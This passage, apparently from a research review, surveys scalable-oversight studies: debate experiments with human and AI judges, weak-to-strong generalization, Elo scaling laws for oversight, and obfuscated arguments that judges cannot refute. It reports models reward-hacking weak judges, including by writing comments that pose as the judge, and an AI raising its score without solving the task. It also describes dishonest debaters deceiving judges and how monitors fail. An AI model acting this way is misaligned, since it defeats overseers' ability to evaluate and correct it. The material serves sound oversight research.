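Debate researchers also used the QuALITY stories, at first without success. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a story to write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading both arguments did not make judges more accurate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues then found in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) that adding a round of counter-arguments did not help either.

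The judges in those studies had 90 seconds to skim the story, and may have learned more from that than from the arguments. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, therefore hid the story from judges completely. Two debaters who had read it could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could question both debaters and continue for as many rounds as seemed useful, with a small points penalty.

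Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, mostly from New York University's debating team, who took turns as debaters and judges. Judges chose the right answer to a question about a story in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultations with a single human adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The debates were about a third shorter than the consultations. On average the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story, so the judges were not simply reading it for themselves.

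Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultations, partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving them. In consultations, they were right more often when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one.

AI debaters did help in an experiment published a few months later. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had a model write 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive. Human judges scored 88% after debates, 78% after consultations with an AI adviser and 60% without any help. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made them less accurate. This is encouraging for debate because AI systems have become more persuasive, but Khan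 and colleagues did not test whether the same is true of human judges.

These experiments leave little room for a better judge to stand out. Michael and colleagues estimate that even a judge who had read the story would agree with the official answer only about 92.5% of the time, because some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong official answer. A brilliant judge could therefore beat the average by only eight or nine percentage points.

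Michael and colleagues also examined the two dozen or so debates that judges got wrong. Many of these errors had more than one cause. In 46% of the debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38% the judge overlooked a clear argument, in 29% the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition, and in 25% the judge stopped after a single round. A more intelligent judge might resist the false intuition, but a simple rule could prevent judges from stopping too early. Greater intelligence would not help a judge weigh evidence that neither debater presented.

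Khan and colleagues found that judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who only read a transcript, so a sharp judge might not gain much from being able to ask for the missing evidence. They also found that weak arguments from the honest side were the most common cause of error, so better debaters might have helped more than better judges in both studies.

### Claims on which judges already have a view

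An evaluator may have strong opinions about AI, but hardly anyone has opinions about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. More recent experiments use real claims that people may already have opinions about.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream beliefs about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Judges gave an initial verdict on a claim and then heard either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

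Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63% to 70% overall, and by about seven points in each group. With consultation, accuracy was about 60%. When judges began with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, about half of them abandoned that answer. In debates, where an opponent could answer the false argument, only 12% to 20% of initially correct judges switched to the wrong answer, depending on how confident they had been.

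In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose less politically charged subjects that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They recruited 507 people online and arranged for about half to start with a false belief, for example that no supersonic passenger aircraft ever existed. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than those in the earlier studies, and each wrote three arguments of up to 100 words.

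Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultation left it at about 50%. The gain from debate was a substantial correction of false beliefs, but judges ended only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. The main debate group had about 90 judges, too few to rule out luck as the reason they ended above 50%. The consultation group also started ten points higher, so the two groups are hard to compare.

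| Study | Questions | After consultation | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Hidden story, human debaters | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Hidden story, AI debaters | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Unfamiliar science and technology | 49% | 58% |

Judges were nine or ten points more accurate after debate than after consultation in all four studies, but their accuracy varied by much more than that between studies. They were most accurate when debaters could show them quotations guaranteed to be genuine. Checkable evidence may therefore matter more than having an opponent, though the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. The 60-page argument would contain such evidence for its experiments, but much less for its claims about a model that does not exist.

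These comparisons probably also make debate look more useful than it would be in a laboratory. Advisers in these experiments argue for the wrong answer half the time, while a good AI model that chooses its own answer is right more than half the time. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which an oversight method had helped human judges more than consulting a modern frontier model that argued for its own answer.

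### How much judges differ

None of these teams set out to compare judges of different intelligence, and how they selected judges makes that comparison harder to do afterwards. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept the 21 whose verdicts agreed best with other judges' and who gave the best explanations. They avoided selecting on correct answers because a laboratory would not have correct answers to check against. But the judge a laboratory would most want to keep, one who is right when everyone else is wrong, would also score badly on agreement.

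Michael and colleagues report large differences between judges. The best two were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Luck explains some of this, because the 19 judges averaged only about eight debates each, out of 154 in total. If every judge had an 84% chance of being right in each debate, two judges picked in advance would have about one chance in 500 of getting all 36 right. But these two were picked afterwards because they had done best, which makes their record less surprising.

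Recchia and colleagues provide better evidence. In their second study, each person answered 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In the main experiment, 106 paid freelancers checked GPT-4's answers online, for about 20 minutes each. Another ten people did the research without help from AI.

People working with and without AI help both got about 74% of the questions right, but the SD of their scores was 12 percentage points without AI, compared with 4 to 6 points among people who saw the model's answers. Two of the ten people working without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people with AI help, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Luck alone would produce an SD of about 6 points over 48 questions, so the people with AI help showed no clear differences in skill. People who rely on the same adviser tend to get similar scores whatever their own ability, so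 experiments with AI help may hide how much judges differ.

If luck alone would produce an SD of 6 points, the observed SD of 12 implies an SD of about 10 points for skill, because variances add. A judge 1 SD more skilled than average would then score about 10 points higher, which is close to what judges in the other studies gained from hearing a debate instead of a single adviser. Intelligence is only one part of that skill. If its correlation with judging skill were 0.3, a judge with 30 extra IQ points would score about 6 percentage points higher. That would be useful but not transformative, and the estimate could be far off because it is based on ten people.

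Recchia and colleagues measured reasoning ability in their first study, which is rare in this research. Accuracy correlated with numeracy (0.25) and with the ability to judge whether conclusions follow from their premises (0.15), but not with scores on two other reasoning tests. Numeracy no longer significantly predicted accuracy in statistical models that controlled for other factors.

The experiment could hardly have shown a strong link between numeracy and accuracy even if one existed, because each of the 192 participants answered only four questions. With so few questions, luck gave their scores an SD of about 23 points. If their true accuracies had an SD of 10 points, a correlation of 0.6 between numeracy and true accuracy would shrink to 0.24 between numeracy and measured scores. A study of judge intelligence needs to give each judge many more questions.

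Paying judges for accuracy does not seem to be an easy alternative to finding better ones. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, later participants could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer, but they did about as well as earlier participants without the bonus. Most of the later participants also did not use the extra research time they were allowed.

### Whether debate needs a minimum quality of judge

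The estimate of 6 points assumes that accuracy rises steadily with ability. Debate might instead fail with judges below some level of ability and work very well with judges above it. A small improvement in judges near that level would then raise accuracy a lot.

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argue in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that only experiments on people can settle how human rationality, emotion and bias will affect attempts to align AI. An important uncertainty for debate is whether honest arguments have an advantage with real judges. Judges may differ in whether they recognise good rebuttals more often than they fall for misleading ones.

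Suppose a debate consists of 11 separate disputes, and the judge sides with whichever debater wins more of them. A judge who decides each dispute correctly 55% of the time will choose the right debater 63% of the time, while one who is correct 45% of the time will do so only 37% of the time. With 101 disputes, the figures are 84% and 16%. Adding disputes therefore magnifies the effect of a judge being slightly better or worse than chance.

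A real threshold would probably be less sharp than this, because a judge's errors are not independent. One false belief can lead a judge to decide many disputes wrongly. The threshold would also depend on the subject, since a judge may be right 70% of the time about software bugs and 45% of the time about how future AI systems will behave.

The human experiments do not show such a threshold. In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate helped both groups of judges by about the same amount, but the groups differed in their beliefs about COVID-19, not necessarily in ability. Carro and colleagues found that some weaker AI models became less accurate after reading a debate, as we would expect if there were a threshold, but these models differ from people in many other ways.

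### Gaps in information and gaps in reasoning

The debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment had read the story, but the judge had not. A debater can often close this information gap with one quotation. If the question is whether a character was at a party, a sentence from the story that places him elsewhere will persuade almost any judge.

The evaluator can read every page of the 60-page argument but might not see why one sentence makes it fail. An honest debater can point to the sentence and explain the problem, but a dishonest debater can argue just as fluently that there is no problem. The evaluator then has to work out which debater is right, and quoting more of the text does not help because the gap is in reasoning.

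Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the strong and weak sides in their experiment differed only in access to information, and that future models may reason better than their judges. Michael and colleagues list the same limitation. Other experiments gave the strong side different advantages, but most of these were not mainly in reasoning either. In Bowman and colleagues' experiments, participants answering questions about stories lacked time, and those answering exam questions often lacked knowledge. Carro and colleagues chose debaters that outperform their AI judges on general benchmarks, but their human judges mainly lacked facts about unfamiliar technology.

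Hiding a text is practical because it lets experimenters create an expert in half an hour and be reasonably sure of the right answer. To create a gap in reasoning instead, they need problems that the debaters understand much better than the judges do, and a way to know the answer without relying on the debaters.

Experiments that hide a text from the judge probably make debate look better than it would be for alignment research, because debaters can give a judge information more easily than reasoning ability. They probably also understate the value of an intelligent judge, because nearly everyone can easily understand a decisive quotation. Similar scores from judges of differing ability would therefore be poor evidence against enhancement.

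### An experiment on judge intelligence

To test the effect of judge intelligence directly, researchers would need to give every judge the same information and vary only how well they reason. They could invent a subject that nobody knows, such as an imaginary machine that moves between thousands of states, some of which are forbidden. A two-page rulebook would describe the machine, and judges would read arguments that it can never reach a forbidden state from a given starting point. A computer could find the right answers by trying every sequence of moves.

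The task resembles a safety argument but needs no machine learning knowledge. Half of the arguments would be sound, and each of the others would contain one planted error that leads to a false conclusion. Researchers could make the arguments harder by adding steps or by making the error depend on several rules at once. All judges would study the rules beforehand and take a test on them, so researchers could tell whether a judge who failed had misunderstood the rules or had reasoned badly about them.

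The researchers would first estimate each person's general intelligence with several tests. Unlike Bowman and colleagues, they would keep the most able participants, and they would recruit extra people from the top of the range. About one person in 740 scores at least 3 SD above average, so finding 50 in the general population would mean testing about 37,000 people. Recruiting through mathematics competitions would be cheaper, but those people would have more practice at this sort of reasoning, and the researchers would have to measure that practice.

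Researchers would then randomly assign judges of every ability level to one of three conditions: reading the argument alone, discussing it with one AI adviser, or hearing two AI systems debate it. The adviser and debaters would be the same model, one skilled enough to defend a false argument well. About 200 judges per condition would usually be enough to detect a correlation of 0.2 between intelligence and accuracy within that condition, but comparing the conditions would take more judges.

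Each judge would assess 48 arguments, as in Recchia and colleagues' second study. A true correlation of 0.6 would then appear as about 0.5, compared with 0.24 if each judge assessed only four arguments. Judges would earn more for correct verdicts and lose money for confident mistakes. Because a suspicious judge could catch every error by rejecting everything, the researchers would count false acceptances separately from rejections of sound work and ask judges who rejected an argument to identify the faulty step.

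A judge can accept a false claim because the check fails to catch it or because the judge carries out the check incorrectly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a theoretical paper about fallible human verifiers, treats the rates of these two errors separately. Researchers could measure them separately by giving some judges a good checking procedure and letting others devise their own. If intelligent judges were better only at devising checks, a laboratory could have a few of them write procedures for everyone else. It would need more intelligent judges if they were also much better at carrying out the checks.

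The most useful result would be how intelligence and debate combine. The table gives invented accuracies for three possible outcomes.

| Possible outcome | Average judge, alone | Average judge, with debate | Judge 2 SD above average, alone | Judge 2 SD above average, with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits add up | 60% | 70% | 72% | 82% |
| Debate replaces intelligence | 60% | 73% | 72% | 75% |
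| Debate needs an able judge | 60% | 57% | 72% | 90% |

If the benefits of debate and judge intelligence add up, a laboratory would want both. If debate replaces intelligence, the laboratory could have ordinary judges listen to a good opposing debater, and would gain little from enhancing them. The case for enhancement would be strongest if debate failed with ordinary judges but worked with able ones.

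The experiment could not include anyone as intelligent as the people Benson-Tilsen hopes for, but it could show whether greater intelligence still helps judges at 3 SD above average, and how that benefit changes as the arguments get harder. If judges at 3 SD do much better than others on 20-step arguments but no better on 200-step ones, their advantage covers only a limited range of AI work, and the researchers could measure where it ends.

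## How oversight weakens as the gap between judge and AI grows

Many studies of oversight use a weak model to stand in for the human judge and a stronger model to stand in for a future AI system. They use a model as the judge because researchers can easily replace it with a more capable one, whereas they can't raise a person's IQ by 30 points for an experiment. This lets them vary the capability gap while keeping the questions and rules the same.

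This substitution assumes that a weak model misjudges a strong one for much the same reasons a person would misjudge a superhuman system. The evidence for that is mixed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that in the standard comparison, models, like people, judge less accurately after consultancy than after debate. In Carro and colleagues' study, though, debate corrected people's false beliefs but made some weaker models less accurate. A weaker model also tends to know less as well as reason worse, so comparing two model judges does not separate intelligence from knowledge, which the baseball experiment tried to do.

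### Weak models as judges

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 argue before four judges: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. All four are very weak by 2026 standards. Some questions were about a text hidden from the judge, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Others covered mathematics, logic and science, and for these the judge could see everything the debaters saw, so any gap between them was in ability.

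More capable judges were generally more accurate, but the benefit they got from debate did not rise steadily with capability. On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better answering alone than after reading a debate. GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear gain. Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest judge, did worse after reading a debate between copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to learn much from the arguments, and that Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger model to learn from. These results weakly support the idea that debate needs an able judge.

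In another version of the experiment, the adviser chose which answer to defend, as a real AI system would. Judges who heard only the adviser were about as convinced by its wrong answers as by its right ones. When the adviser faced an opponent, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested newer models on programming problems and abstract visual puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's score combined its success at recognising right solutions and wrong ones. The critic raised that score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no clear difference in the other two.

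The critic helped even when the gap was wide. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose solutions it judged, could solve 62.5%. The critic still raised Flash's score by 14 points. The gap was narrower on the programming problems, where OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% and the model it judged could solve 68%, but gpt-oss-20B showed no clear gain from the critic.

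The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what it said. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, depending on the format, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a laboratory could test whether its evaluators still do their own checking when they have a critic, without waiting for human enhancement.

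### Turning a gap into a chance of success

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the gap grows. They had 14 language models play games in which an overseer tries to detect or stop an opponent. They then gave each model an Elo rating in each role. Elo ratings, best known from chess, predict the result of a match from the difference between two players' ratings:

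win probability = 1/(1 + 10^(gap/400))

Here the gap is the opponent's rating minus the overseer's. An overseer 400 points behind has a 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, chance of winning. Halving the gap to 200 points raises that chance to about 24%, and closing the gap raises it to 50%. Gaining 200 points always multiplies the odds of winning by about 3.2, but the practical benefit depends on where the overseer starts. An overseer 800 points behind who gains 200 points goes from a 1% chance to only 3%.

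Engels and colleagues compared models' skill at oversight with their general ability, which they measured using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. These ratings measure general ability imperfectly, because people may prefer an answer for reasons other than the model's intelligence.

| Game | Overseer's task | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Opponent's skill as general ability rises | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point general gap |
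|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | Rises faster than the opponent's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault planted in a program | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain an AI in a role-play | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The success rate for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who guesses at random would be right half the time. All four rates are extrapolations, because the models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377.

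The rates assume "nested" oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. They do not describe a single overseer facing a much stronger opponent. Nested oversight succeeds only if every step does, and Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that made this most likely.

Splitting the gap into more steps helps only if the game favours the overseer. Suppose neither side has an advantage at equal general ability, and general ability converts to skill one for one. A single 400-point step then succeeds 9% of the time. Two 200-point steps each succeed 24% of the time, so both succeed about 6% of the time. If the overseer instead has a 400-point advantage at equal ability, the single step succeeds 50% of the time and the two steps together succeed 58% of the time. A laboratory might therefore gain more by designing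 a task that favours the overseer than by adding steps. This calculation treats the steps as independent, but when one model misses a flaw, the next may miss it too.

### When general ability does not become skill at oversight

The Elo example assumes that the overseer gains 200 points in the game itself, but a more intelligent overseer may gain much less. Engels and colleagues model how skill at a task depends on general ability, using a line with a flat stretch at each end. Below some level of general ability, a player cannot do the task at all, and a small improvement makes no difference. Above some higher level, the player already does it as well as possible. Between the two, skill rises at a rate that depends on the task.

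Engels and colleagues found this pattern in a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 is sure to win, because the opponent can then reach only 17 to 20. The same reasoning applies to 11, 6 and 1. Once a model has worked this out, more intelligence does not improve its play. Some checking, such as rerunning an experiment to confirm a score, is probably similar. Engels and colleagues' success estimates for the four oversight games assume that neither side reaches a plateau.

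The slope between the plateaus determines how much a given improvement helps an overseer. Suppose the overseer starts 400 points behind in a game and gains 200 points of general ability, while the opponent stays the same.

| Oversight points gained per point of general ability | Remaining gap | Overseer's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 350 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 300 | 15% |
| 1 | 200 | 24% |
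| 1.5 | 100 | 36% |

If each point of general ability adds only half a point of oversight ability, the benefit falls from 15 percentage points to 6. The code-review game is discouraging because the overseer's performance barely rose with general ability. Its opponents' performance rose steeply, but this is less worrying than it looks. More capable models were better at producing faults that worked, but those faults were no more likely to escape the reviewer. The programs were also simpler than real software, and many of the faults would have been obvious to a person.

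The results for debate are more encouraging. More capable judges performed better on three of the four sets of questions, while more capable debaters were rated about the same as weaker ones. If human judges follow this pattern, smarter judges would be more accurate, and their accuracy would not fall as the debaters improve. However, Engels and colleagues assume that the two debaters oppose each other, and more advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

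### When the AI learns from the judge's verdicts

The models in those games did not train on the overseer's decisions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its answers correct.

The judge's approval kept rising during training, but accuracy peaked and then fell. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of the model's solutions included comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

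Adding a critic that also learned during training kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for being correct. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters more than the higher peak because a laboratory that did not know the right answers could not tell when to stop training.

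Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The model learned faster how to fool this judge. But when the model could reply to the critic, it became nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. A better procedure can therefore partly make up for a weaker judge. The procedure also needed a word limit for the critic, which otherwise won nearly every time by writing at length.

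Kenton and colleagues describe a weaker judge as easier to exploit, but their experiment does not show whether the gap between judge and AI matters or only the judge's own ability. If only the gap matters, an enhanced judge's advantage disappears as AI systems improve, but some of it may last if the judge's own ability also matters.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems, using a range of models as judges. In one comparison, a judge with a larger advantage over the model in training was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a judge that had a smaller advantage but was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across 12 pairings, judges that were better at this before training generally took longer to be fooled or approved fewer wrong answers by the end, and the link was clearer for the number of wrong answers approved.

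Judges of about the same size also differed a lot. Training raised the share of wrong answers that a Qwen judge approved by 37% of the distance between its original level and 100%. The figure was 67% for a Llama judge and 85% for an OLMo judge. A general measure such as size may therefore be a poor guide to which judges will keep rejecting wrong answers. Wang tested too few pairings to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's ability. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the model they judged, whereas laboratories worry mainly about AI systems that are more capable than their evaluators.

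### When a student outperforms its supervisor

A capable model might learn the right lesson from a supervisor who makes mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by training strong models on answers from weaker ones. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (student's best score − supervisor's score)

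The student's best score is the score it gets after training on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and its best score is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor's score and its own best.

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin depended on the task. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between itself and a GPT-2-level model. An extra training objective that encouraged it to trust its own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when the gap was small but almost nothing with the weakest supervisors. When predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

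Crossing a large gap in several smaller steps helped with chess, but made little or no difference on the other tasks. A larger gap also created a risk of overtraining. Students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues could find the best moment to stop training only by checking against the correct answers.

Later theoretical work helps explain these results. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization (2026)* describes a mathematical setting in which weak supervision draws out what the student already knows. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization (2025)* finds that the main limits come from the supervisor's quality and from training the student too closely on the supervisor's answers. Neither paper shows how to supply knowledge the student lacks. If an AI system has no good evidence about how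 the larger model in the 60-page argument will behave, better training on evaluators' verdicts will not create that evidence.

By the same formula, a better supervisor helps most when the student recovers little of the gap. If the supervisor's score rises by 10 percentage points and the share recovered stays the same, a student that recovers 80% of the gap gains only 2 points, while one that recovers 10% gains 9. So enhanced evaluators would matter most on tasks where models generalise badly from weak supervision. Predicting which answers people prefer was one of those tasks, and it is closer to an evaluator's job than solving chess puzzles is.

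In Anthropic's April 2026 trial, copies of Claude closed 97% of the gap, which suggests that better training methods can achieve much more than Burns and colleagues did. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that Claude's best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. A third method improved Claude Sonnet 4 by half a point in Anthropic's own training system, too little to distinguish from noise.

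Claude also raised its score without solving the problem, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They recommend testing such methods on entirely new data, but that requires correct answers, which a laboratory would not have for research that nobody can grade.

### Why rating points do not translate into IQ points

These results support a general expectation that oversight gets harder as the gap grows and that abler judges often do better. They do not show how much better a person with 30 extra IQ points would do, because there is no accepted way to convert between Elo ratings, which summarise results against particular opponents, and IQ scores, which rank people against one another.

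Researchers could estimate how IQ points convert to Elo points on a single task by having people with known IQs oversee the same AI system. Suppose people who score 15 IQ points higher succeed 30% of the time instead of 24%. By the Elo formula, that difference equals about 53 rating points. The same 15 IQ points might correspond to far more Elo points in a debate about an unfamiliar proof and almost none in a replication. The estimate would apply only to the range of people tested, and researchers disagree about how wide the human range is compared with the gap between humans and a superhuman system.

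Even with a good conversion, people and models would still make different mistakes. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and the model in training had similar designs and training data, while people overseeing superhuman AI may fail in quite different ways. Burns and colleagues expect future models to represent human behaviour well, which may make human mistakes easier to imitate than a small model's. Experience at AI laboratories does not yet settle the matter either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research (2026)* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, and no known research on extending human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research produces.

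## Obfuscated arguments and what a smarter judge could do about them

Experiments can cover only the gaps in ability between judge and AI that researchers can create today. Theorists have studied much wider gaps by modelling the judge as a weak computer and the AI systems as powerful ones, then working out which questions the judge could still settle. Their early results were very encouraging for debate. But when people tried debating hard physics problems, they found false arguments that neither the judge nor the honest debater could refute.

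### How one line of dispute can settle a large question

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to win debates. The two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, take turns making short statements, and training rewards each for persuading the judge that it gave the most true and useful information.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would branch into many other points, such as beaches and the weather, but the judge hears only this one line of argument. If both debaters always choose their strongest point, the outcome of that line is good evidence about all the others.

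The same method can settle questions that would take a judge far too long to work out. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below about a trillion. Bob thinks the total is wrong, so Alice must also state how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob picks that half. After 40 halvings they disagree about whether a single number is prime, so the judge only has to do some addition and test that number.

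Irving and colleagues also tried the game on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that was given only six pixels of each image, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, though. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true in every setting.

### What the comparison with PSPACE means

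Computer scientists sort problems by the resources needed to solve them. P contains the problems that a computer can solve reasonably quickly. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes every problem in P and every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Counting the primes below a very large number and playing perfectly in a version of Go with a limited number of turns are also in PSPACE.

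A judge who answers questions unaided can settle only problems in P, but one who checks answers proposed by an AI system can settle problems in NP. Letting a second system point out a flaw allows the judge to settle harder problems, and so does each additional round of replies. Irving and colleagues proved that with enough rounds and perfect play, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. This means that someone who can do only short calculations could supervise systems whose calculations are far too long for anyone to repeat. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since they do not expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

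The judge may also need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses cross-examination, in which Alice writes down the result of every step of a calculation and Bob points to one that does not follow. If there are a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits, or yes-or-no answers, to find out which step Bob chose, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Three more bits give the disputed result and the two earlier results it depends on. The judge reads 23 bits in total, and would gain nothing from being able to read ten times as much.

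But Bob has to find the false step. The proof assumes that both debaters are all-powerful, so Bob always can.

### How human debaters hid their errors

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems in which people played the debaters. Dishonest debaters were evasive, so the researchers made both sides state their claims in a fixed format. Some judges were inattentive or reasoned badly, so the researchers accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly. Judges also had to get at least one easy physics problem wrong, to make sure they could not solve the debated problems themselves.

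These changes did not stop one dishonest strategy. A debater could build an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither debater can find the faulty step. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false only from solving the problem another way, which did not show which step of the opponent's argument was wrong.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test confirms that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors, which are extremely hard to find. A dishonest debater who claims that the number is prime can split this into two claims, that it has no factors below some number X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to make progress on factoring the number to say which. The dishonest debater can then split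 each claim again.

They also give a recipe that works for any false claim. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true as far as anyone knows, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then my claim". The first assertion is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, so exactly one is false. Knowing that the original claim is false does not help anyone tell which. The debater can defend each assertion by splitting it in a similar way. After 20 rounds there are 1,048,576 assertions, and exactly one is false.

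The honest debater can say only that each assertion has a small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who trusts it, and another who insists that it contains an error somewhere. Any step the judge checks will almost certainly be correct.

In the physics debates, an honest argument could have around 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. The largest disagreement over any basic claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. If an argument needs 30 independent claims to be true, it has a 74% chance of being right when each claim is 99% likely, but only a 29% chance when each is 96% likely. A judge who could reliably tell 96% from 99% would do much better on arguments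 of this length, but Barnes and Christiano call that standard "probably unreasonable".

They concluded that the hopes based on PSPACE had been too optimistic. If the debaters have limited computing power, people can trust only conclusions that the debaters can verify with that power. In the complexity-class analogy, this reduces debate's reach from PSPACE to MA, a class close to NP.

### One false step in a million

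Suppose an argument has 1,000,000 steps, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. The judge has time to inspect one block of steps. A judge who can take in 100 steps will catch the error in one debate out of 10,000, and an enhanced judge who can take in 1,000 will catch it in one out of 1,000.

The tenfold gain barely helps a judge decide whether to accept the argument. In the table, half of all submitted arguments are sound, and each of the others contains one false step.

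| Steps inspected | Chance of catching the false step | Chance that an argument is sound if the judge finds no error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 50.0025% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50.025% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 50.25% |
| 500,000 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 900,000 | 90% | 90.9% |
| 990,000 | 99% | 99.0% |

The judge has to inspect nearly the whole argument before finding no errors is good evidence that the argument is sound. A laboratory could also get the same tenfold gain by having ten ordinary judges each inspect a different block. The gain would be more useful in training, where a laboratory can run many debates and penalise a system whenever a judge catches it making a false argument. The laboratory would need about 1,000 debates instead of 10,000 to catch one false argument.

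Even these figures overstate what the judge could do. An AI system could check a million simple steps, so an argument that defeats the debaters must be much longer or contain steps they cannot assess. Showing that RSA-2048 has no factors by checking each possibility would mean ruling out roughly 10³⁰⁸ numbers.

### Following a shorter proof

A judge can reject an argument without finding the false step if there is another way to see that the conclusion is false. For example, anyone who understands a fast primality test can reject the claim that RSA-2048 is prime without reading the argument for it. The honest debater can supply the test, so the judge only has to follow it.

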